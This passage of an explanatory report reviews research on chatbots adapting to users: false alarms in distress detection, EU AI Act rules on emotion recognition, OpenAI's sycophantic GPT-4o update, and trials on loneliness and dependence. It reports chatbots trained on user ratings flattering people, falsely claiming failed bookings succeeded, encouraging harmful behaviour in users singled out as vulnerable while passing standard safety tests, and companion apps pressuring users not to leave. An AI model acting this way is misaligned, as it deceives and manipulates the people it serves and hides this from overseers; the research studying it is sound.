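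Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose 2% of conversations involve acute distress. A detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent in 95% of the others (its specificity). Out of 10,000 conversations:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute distress | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No acute distress | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

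Of the 670 alarms, 180 are correct, or about 27%. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to 98 and make about 65% of alarms correct. If distress were present in 20% of conversations instead of 2%, as it might be on a crisis line, about 82% of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

The same arithmetic applies to *VocalAffectBench*, where one clip in seven was fearful. The six systems identified 15% of the fearful clips and wrongly labelled about 0.7% of the others "fearful", so 78% of their "fearful" labels were correct. If only 2% of callers were afraid and these rates stayed the same, that share would fall to about 31%, and the systems would still miss 85% of the frightened callers.

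Whether 27% is good enough depends on what the agent does after an alarm. If it only asks "Are you all right?", 490 unnecessary questions in 10,000 conversations may be acceptable in order to reach 180 people. The same error rate would be unacceptable if the agent called the police.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The preamble to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act includes some of the scientific doubts, stating that expressions of emotion vary between cultures, between situations and even within one person. Article 3 defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. This is data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or voice. EVI's scoring of a caller's voice appears to fit this definition, but software that only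 detects whispering does not, unless it uses the whispering to infer an emotion.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines on the ban, the European Commission says that a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger. The ban doesn't cover tracking the anger of customers. In November 2026, Hume suggested that call centres could ask its newest model how patient an agent sounds. If the agent is a human employee in the EU, that use could fall under the ban.

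Outside workplaces and schools, Article 50 requires organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, with an exception for some law enforcement. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The Act also classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, which adds duties such as testing and human oversight. Those added duties were due to apply from the same date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

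The definition does not cover text alone, because the content of a written message is not biometric data. A companion chatbot that infers loneliness from what someone types therefore has no duty under these rules to tell them. If it inferred loneliness from their typing rhythm, it would be using biometric data, according to the Commission's guidelines.

Models that take in speech directly are harder to classify because the definition depends on a system's purpose, and a general-purpose voice model may respond to a caller's fear even though nobody built it to recognise emotion. A company that passes emotion labels to its agent could therefore have clearer legal duties than one whose model reacts to the same voice without labelling the emotion.

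## What happens when chatbots are trained on user approval

A voice agent that labels a caller's mood adapts to one person at a time, but companies can also change how a chatbot treats everyone by training it on what users approve of. ChatGPT users can send explicit signals by rating a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI added a training signal based on these ratings to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and had to withdraw the new version within days.

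### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

After a model's initial training, OpenAI refines it with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weights on these signals determine how much of one quality the system gives up for another, as in a feed's ranking score.

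The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was the extra reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not report removing the changes one at a time to find the cause, unlike xAI, which tested the lines of Grok's prompt this way.

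The new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's behaviour. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, and the small group with the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because trial users had responded well. It later described this as the wrong call.

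The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to win ratings through flattery would have looked like an improvement.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

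OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B test results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, invite some users to try new versions early and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" instead. Whether that helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction.

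### When changing the user pays

Suppose training rewards a chatbot for user approval, measured from 0 to 1 on each turn of a conversation. In this example, with invented numbers, an honest reply always scores 0.5. Flattery scores only 0.4 at first because the user finds it a little hollow, but it makes the user dependent on praise, and every later turn then scores 0.9.

| Strategy | First turn | Each later turn | Total over one turn | Total over five turns |
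|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Flattery | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.0 |

Training favours honesty if it counts only the next reply, but flattery if it counts all five turns. Flattery already scores higher after two turns, at 1.3 compared with 1.0 for honesty.

Developers often make later rewards count for less. If each turn counts g times as much as the one before, in a conversation with no fixed end, flattery wins when

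0.4 + 0.9(g + g² + …) > 0.5(1 + g + g² + …),

which simplifies to g > 0.2. Flattery therefore pays even if each turn counts only a quarter as much as the previous one. Training reinforces whatever earns more, and here a changed user is worth more than an unchanged one.

The GPT-4o update probably had a simpler cause. OpenAI's description suggests that users liked the agreeable replies straight away, so even training on single replies would have favoured them. Training for approval over a longer period can help in that situation, because people may come to regret the flattery. In the example, however, it causes the chatbot to flatter, because the later approval comes from someone the flattery has already changed. A measure of long-term satisfaction would avoid this only if it accounted for what the user would have wanted without the chatbot's influence.

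### Recommenders that shift preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to build that comparison into a recommender. They simulated users, representing each user's preference as a direction on a circle, starting at around 130 degrees. At each step, a user picks an item from a list and engages with it more the closer it is to their current preference. Their preference then drifts towards what they expect to be offered, a rule borrowed from economics.

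In some parts of the circle, users choose less randomly, so a system can satisfy them more reliably. A recommender that maximises engagement over many steps can therefore do better by moving them there. In the simulation, it gathered users with a range of tastes into one narrow region. A recommender that maximised engagement only for the next choice pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

Carroll and colleagues then proposed a penalty. The penalised system estimates how much a user would value the chosen items under three sets of preferences: their current ones, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed on a feed of random items. The random feed is a proxy for how tastes change without a recommender. The system maximises the sum of the three values. The table shows the results, where higher numbers are better.

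| Recommender | Value now | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term system produced the highest engagement by showing people things that their earlier selves would not have wanted. The penalty largely stopped this, but it also cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it willingly.

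A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so the team also trained a model to infer them from records of what users saw and chose. A penalised system trained with this model did almost as well, with a sum of 15.52. The inferred preferences were less reliable for measuring harm, giving an unpenalised system a sum of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company using the method might correctly identify the worse of two systems but underestimate how bad it is.

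The simulation shows that an incentive to manipulate users can exist, but it doesn't show how common that incentive is. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation is rewarded, and real preferences may be harder to change, as political attitudes were in Kalra's month-long experiment. The penalty also discourages good changes. Someone who comes to love jazz through a recommender has moved away from both comparison points, and so has someone it has drawn into gambling.

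### Learning which users reward bad advice

A language model can influence people in more ways than a recommender can, because it writes its own content. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also used simulated users, this time played by other language models. The main chatbot was Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked with the simulated users, they rated the conversations up or down, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings.

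They used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that it had booked their ticket.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful rated the conversation highly if they did it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
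- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. For the therapy chats, Williams and colleagues then had only some users do so, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% of users rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those vulnerable users while treating the rest properly. It could identify them from background information in the conversation, which described them as gullible or dependent. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

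The earlier example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose flattery makes only 2% of users dependent, and everyone else still gives it 0.4 a turn. Over five turns, flattering everyone scores an average of 2.04, less than the 2.5 from honesty. Flattering only the 2% and being honest with everyone else scores 2.53. The gain is tiny, but training can still produce this behaviour if the conversation contains clues about which users will become dependent. In the therapy chats, the vulnerable users approved immediately rather than several turns later, which makes the pattern easier to learn.

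Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy chats fell only a little. The models' scores on public safety tests did improve, which made the remaining harmful behaviour harder to detect.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, screen out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the therapy and political chats, the screening model recognised most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking chats, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.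 Customers would eventually discover that a ticket was missing, but they might never notice that the chatbot had steered them away from buying one.

Ordinary tests mostly failed to detect the damage. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores showed no difference. A test that contains none of the clues the model has learned to respond to will measure only the behaviour that most users see.

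The researchers also had the models reason in a private scratchpad before replying. The models almost always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good. These justifications aren't reliable evidence of what caused the replies, because a model's written reasoning may not match how it reaches an answer.

These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the team tried training on conversations of up to ten exchanges, training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that a chatbot can learn to exploit people who reward bad advice immediately, but not that it can learn to make people dependent over a long relationship. Another weakness is that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues admit. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would rate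 replies that way.

### Comparing the simulations with a real product

Meta has trained chatbots partly to win users' approval and tested them on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people give to about one in a thousand replies from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward in training a larger Llama 3 model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Three versions of the chatbot, trained with different weights on the predicted hearts, each answered at least a million prompts from the public.

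| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

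The chatbot also learned to say goodbye, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The most heavily trained version said goodbye repeatedly to someone typing gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Training on approval therefore doesn't always keep people talking, and here it came closer to ending conversations. The effect depends on which reaction the company rewards and when users tend to give it.

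Han and colleagues' results match the simulations in some respects. Approval rose while helpfulness fell, and giving approval more weight made both changes larger. Their heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Removing such examples from its training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. In the simulations, training for approval without a strong counterweight led the chatbot to encourage drug use. OpenAI's episode also matches the simulations, since its standard tests did not detect a change that users noticed within days.

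Neither company has reported that its chatbot learned to single out vulnerable people, but Meta's test would probably have missed it. If 2% of a million prompts came from such users, they would have left only about 20 hearts. A 28% rise would bring that to 26, which could easily be chance. The larger gains in companionship don't show whether it happened, because they reflect a difference between topics rather than between people.

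There is also no public evidence that a deployed chatbot has learned to change its users so that they become easier to please. To teach this, training would have to reward much later outcomes, such as whether someone comes back. Han and colleagues found such signals much harder to predict than hearts. They still list retention and trust among the signals to explore next, and rewarding retention would create the kind of incentive in the five-turn example.

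A company could check for targeting with a sock-puppet audit, sending its chatbot identical requests from accounts with different histories before and after training it on user feedback. Outsiders can already compare accounts, but without access to the version from before the training, they can't tell whether users' approval caused any differences they find.

### What flattering advice does to people

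The most cited evidence on people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first found that 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members judge who is at fault in a dispute. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

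These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's behaviour. For general requests for advice, that left a median of 885 replies per model out of 3,027. The team found the same pattern when it included the remaining replies. The models are also old by now. They included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and were tested between March and August 2025, according to Cheng and colleagues' preprint from that year.

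In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified for half of the participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the rest.

People who talked to the approving version afterwards felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change. They rated its replies 9% better and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people read replies to imagined disputes, and the effects on judgement were larger. Telling them a reply came from a person rather than an AI made them trust it more but did not change how much it influenced them.

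The comparison has no neutral chatbot, so part of the one-point gap could come from the disapproving version making people doubt themselves rather than the approving one making them more certain. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that people often took neutral replies as mild approval. A later set of experiments, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), includes a chatbot that presents several perspectives without taking a side, but the experiments deal mainly with how people feel about their relationships afterwards.

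*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people who consulted a chatbot with people who did not. Its 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Each person said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided alone.

The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse. A version instructed to be even more sycophantic brought people together less, but did not push them further apart than deciding alone did.

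Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the useful information the chatbot also supplied and to people expecting some flattery and discounting it. On tasks with a correct answer, using the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The two sets of results can both be right, because an investment task doesn't involve judging whether someone has behaved badly, so agreement is less comforting and easier to discount. Cheng and colleagues also told their approving model not to find fault, so it offered little information that could change anyone's mind. Neither experiment measured how much an ordinary chatbot distorts people's view of their own disputes compared with thinking alone, so the size of that effect remains uncertain.

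Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning helps people discount flattery. They repeated the live chat with 2,610 people, all of whom talked to the approving version. Some saw a banner stating that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, but had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The margins of error don't rule out a small benefit, up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt. Because everyone got the same flattering chatbot, the experiment tests the effect of the warning but can't show whether the original effect of flattery replicates.

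### How much flattery users want

Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy because users prefer it. Conlon and Schwardmann found a limit to that preference. Their participants rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, but the evidence for this was statistically weak.

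*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports similar results from a study in which people talked to an objective chatbot, an ordinary one or one of two sycophantic ones. They rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the ordinary one, which did not differ significantly from the sycophantic ones. People exchanged a similar number of messages with all four, between 3.3 and 3.6 on average, so more flattery did not lead to longer conversations.

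These experiments suggest that many people dislike a chatbot that withholds approval but don't want much more approval than current chatbots give. Training on average ratings might therefore produce moderate flattery. That would still be too much for someone who needs to hear that they are wrong. The average also obscures the minority who reward extreme agreement, whom the simulated chatbots learned to find.

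### Memory, long conversations and newer models

Most tests of sycophancy give a model a single question with no history. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how a user's history with a chatbot affects sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten disputes adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had found the poster at fault. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

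Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile drawn from them. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
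| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Without history, Gemini was the least sycophantic of the five chatbots, but with a memory profile it failed to find fault in about three-quarters of cases. A ranking based on single questions could therefore mislead someone who uses a chatbot with memory.

Knowing the user may not be the main cause of the sycophancy. Jain and colleagues also gave the models long conversations unrelated to any student, mostly about facts and writing tasks, and these raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and that instruction may have had more effect than the profiles' contents. If so, a company could reduce sycophancy by rewriting the instruction, without deleting the profiles.

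Students rated how closely political explanations from two of the models matched their own views. Access to the conversations made no significant difference overall, but the match was closer when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and found that they can also increase sycophancy, which fits the failures that Pulipaka and colleagues found. OpenAI was more cautious in its review of the GPT-4o update, saying it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

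Newer models are not always more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. In the test by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o, but Grok 4.20 endorsed them more often than either. The gap between the two GPT models is probably too large to come only from the choice of passages.

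Like that test, Jain and colleagues' study could not use the companies' memory features, because developers' access to the models doesn't include them. The team built its own memory profiles instead. OpenAI, Google and xAI could measure the effect directly by asking their chatbots the same questions with users' real memories switched on and off.

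## What studies of chatbot users found

Many people turn to chatbots for company or comfort, but such conversations make up a small share of chatbot use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Most of them used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Yet only 1.9% of messages in an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations dealt with relationships or personal reflection, according to Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*.

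The experiments on flattering advice measured how a single conversation affected people's judgement. Researchers have to follow people for longer to learn about loneliness, dependence and well-being. Randomised trials give the clearest evidence of cause and effect, but only for the factors that researchers randomised.

### Nine ways of using ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial with 981 people, run by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They randomly assigned each person an interface (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic the person liked). Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, or about 11 a day each.

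OpenAI lists the outcomes as loneliness, contact with real people, problematic use and emotional dependence. Emotional dependence means relying on a system for emotional support in a way that is hard to reduce or that displaces other support. Neither the interface nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect.

News coverage paid more attention to a correlation. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to chat rather than being randomly assigned an amount of time. If lonely people chatted more because they were lonely, heavy users would be lonelier even if the chatbot affected nobody. Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start, but not easily for later events, such as a break-up in the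 second week that makes someone both lonelier and more inclined to chat. Fang was wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm.

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it also can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one.

### A chatbot tuned to be a friend

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a friendly manner makes people attached to a chatbot. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers they added to the internal calculations of Meta's Llama 3.1 model to change its behaviour. The vector made the model joke, simulate emotion, claim lived experience and show an interest in the user. They set the vector's strength with a multiplier, λ. At λ = 1 the model behaved like a warm friend, at λ = 0 it behaved as usual, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal.

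The 2,028 people in the survey then entered a trial in which they talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five values of λ, from −1 to 1. They also randomised whether the conversations were about the person's emotional life or UK policy, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. About 90% of participants stayed to the end.

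The table compares people's ratings on scales from 0 to 100. The first results column compares the models with positive λ to those with negative λ.

| Rating | Friendly rather than formal model | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Makes me feel understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
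| I rely on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| I will seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

After the first conversation, people rated the friendly models 11 points more engaging than the formal ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, partly because the novelty had worn off and partly because people had come to like the formal models more. A company that trains its chatbot on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly manner a month later.

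Appeal and attachment both peaked at a friendliness level of around λ = 0.5 and fell at λ = 1, where the model may have seemed overbearing. The team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming friendlier. The median model from 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over. Ratings were six points higher with the friendly models and rose over the month for everyone. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. People in a separate study who had talked to the model only once were about half as likely to do so, although the researchers had not assigned people to the two studies at random.

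Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that their sadness at parting increased over the month while their liking for the model fell. That figure alone is weak evidence, because about a quarter of people would have shown this combination by chance if both measures had drifted at random. The comparison between groups is more informative. Friendly models produced one more case for every 23 people than formal models did. Friendly models that discussed emotional topics produced one more case for every 11 people than formal models that discussed politics. None of these people had a diagnosis of dependence, and the study did not test for one.

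The friendly models slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit also shrank. After four weeks, the models had no detectable effect on emotional health, an index based on anxiety, depression and well-being. The estimate was 0.00 ± 0.05 standard deviations (SD), so an average effect as large as the 0.060 SD effect of leaving Facebook is unlikely.

Emotional health was 0.06 SD worse among people who discussed emotional topics than among those who discussed politics. But compared with people who had talked to the model only once, those who discussed emotions for a month were no worse off, while those who discussed politics were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that time spent on emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity more than a direct harm. That interpretation depends on a non-randomised comparison between the two studies.

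### What memory added

Most of these results are about a chatbot's style rather than how it adapts, because λ stayed the same for each person however they reacted. The memory condition is a closer test of adaptation. For half the participants, another model summarised each conversation, recording facts about the person, their preferences and their emotions. The service added these summaries to the system prompt before the next conversation, much as commercial chatbots do.

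When asked whether the AI seemed to remember previous conversations, people whose AI had memory gave an average answer of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for people whose AI did not. Memory did not make the model significantly more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. But it led people to see the model as slightly more like a friend, by three points, and AI in general as more conscious, by 4.5 points.

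One possible reason for these small effects is that a friendly manner already feels personal. Among people whose model had no memory, those who used a friendly model rated it 13 points more personalised than those who used a formal one. A style that is the same for everybody can therefore give people the impression that the model knows them.

This is only partly reassuring about memory. The model had at most a month of short conversations to remember, while ChatGPT may have a far more detailed profile of someone who has used it daily for a year. The trial also didn't measure whether memory made the replies worse. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made several models much more sycophantic when users described a dispute. People might not notice this when rating how engaging a model is.

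Neither this trial nor the one by Fang and colleagues removed adaptation within a conversation. To isolate its effect, researchers would need a comparison group whose chatbot replied as fluently but ignored what the person had just said, and few people would talk to such a chatbot for long.

### Two weeks without AI

Other trials compare using a chatbot with not using one. In one such trial, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming at a follow-up four weeks later. A trial of this size could easily miss an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so the result is mainly evidence against large effects.

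Zhao and colleagues studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Participants received $40 for each week without AI. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical purposes, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

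Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group without AI. People in that group also met others in person more often (by 0.18 SD) and felt more socially supported (by 0.10 SD). They did not spend significantly more or less time working, and their mood and broader well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still 0.16 SD less lonely than the other group.

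This may be because chatbots replace small exchanges between people. For example, someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe may ring their mother. In about 8% of the written answers, people who had gone without AI described turning to others for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. In 9%, they mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* suggests that a chatbot that always agrees might also make talking to other people seem harder.

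These results call for caution because the participants knew which group they were in, and people who give up a product for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). If those who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, that could create a false difference between the groups. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the data for dropouts, but this only corrects for differences they had measured.

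The effect was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but no larger for those who used AI for longer each day. If time spent chatting made people lonely, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. The correlation with heavy use in the trial by Fang and colleagues may therefore reflect who becomes a heavy user more than the effects of heavy use.

This experiment concerns chatbots in general rather than their adaptation to users. A search engine that answered every question just as well, without adapting to anyone, might also keep people from asking their friends.

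### Short-term relief from loneliness

Experiments by Julian De Freitas, a business professor at Harvard, and his colleagues appear to contradict the result on giving up AI. Their paper in the Journal of Consumer Research has the title *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, describes three of its experiments:

- People spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount with GPT-3 and the stranger, and did not fall in the other two groups.
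- People who talked to GPT-4 every day for a week were less lonely on most days, though not all, than people who did not.
- GPT-4 reduced loneliness more than writing in a journal.

Tappin argues that the effect of a chatbot always depends on what the person would have done instead. A chatbot may be better company than YouTube but worse than a friend. None of these experiments included time with friends or family. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people without AI could choose what to do with the time, and some spent it with other people. The two sets of results are compatible if chatbots comfort people who would otherwise be alone but also make it slightly easier to stay alone.

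The same question applies to trials of chatbots built for treatment. In a four-week trial, Therabot, a chatbot that experts had tuned for mental health care, reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with being on a waiting list. Being on a waiting list can itself make people feel worse, but it may be the realistic alternative for someone facing months without a therapist. A general-purpose chatbot, or a companion that acts jealous, such as Ani, might not have the same benefits.

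### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues also examined how companion apps respond when someone tries to leave. They had a GPT model play a user on six apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After four exchanges, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies to these messages from each app, and two people classified those that put emotional pressure on the user.

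The classification has six categories, including replies in which the companion implied that leaving would hurt it, pressed the user with questions, or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. The argument Carlos had with Ani after telling it he wanted no more intimacy was a more extreme example of the same behaviour.

This part of the research is closer to the audits of TikTok than to the trials, because it shows how the products react to a user within a conversation. A farewell is an explicit signal that the person wants to stop, but these replies discourage them from leaving. The apps did this after only four exchanges, so the behaviour doesn't depend on a long relationship or a detailed memory. Simulated users can't show how the replies make real people feel.

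Chatbots don't have to prolong conversations. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too readily when the company rewarded it for getting heart reactions from users. A company that rewards time spent talking would have a reason to encourage its chatbot to keep users talking.

### Grief after an update

Companies can suddenly change a chatbot that people use as a companion. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that De Freitas and colleagues studied two such changes by analysing 54,861 Reddit posts. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which many ChatGPT users found colder than GPT-4o. The team compared posts from the 30 days before and after each update.

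| Measure | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about loss that mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Because the rise was sudden, the updates probably caused the change in what people posted. But the rise doesn't show that 38% of Replika users were upset, because angry users may have started posting while contented ones had no reason to. Software classified the emotion in the posts, and the word "depressed" in a post doesn't establish that the user had clinical depression.

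These updates changed the chatbot for everyone rather than adapting it to individual users, and people grieved because it no longer responded to them as it had. De Freitas says attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security and does not consider it a problem in itself, but he sees a danger in how it exposes them to a company's decisions. GPT-5 was meant to flatter people less, which would probably help many of them over time, but the change distressed some users who had come to depend on the older model's warmth.

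### Surveys of companion users

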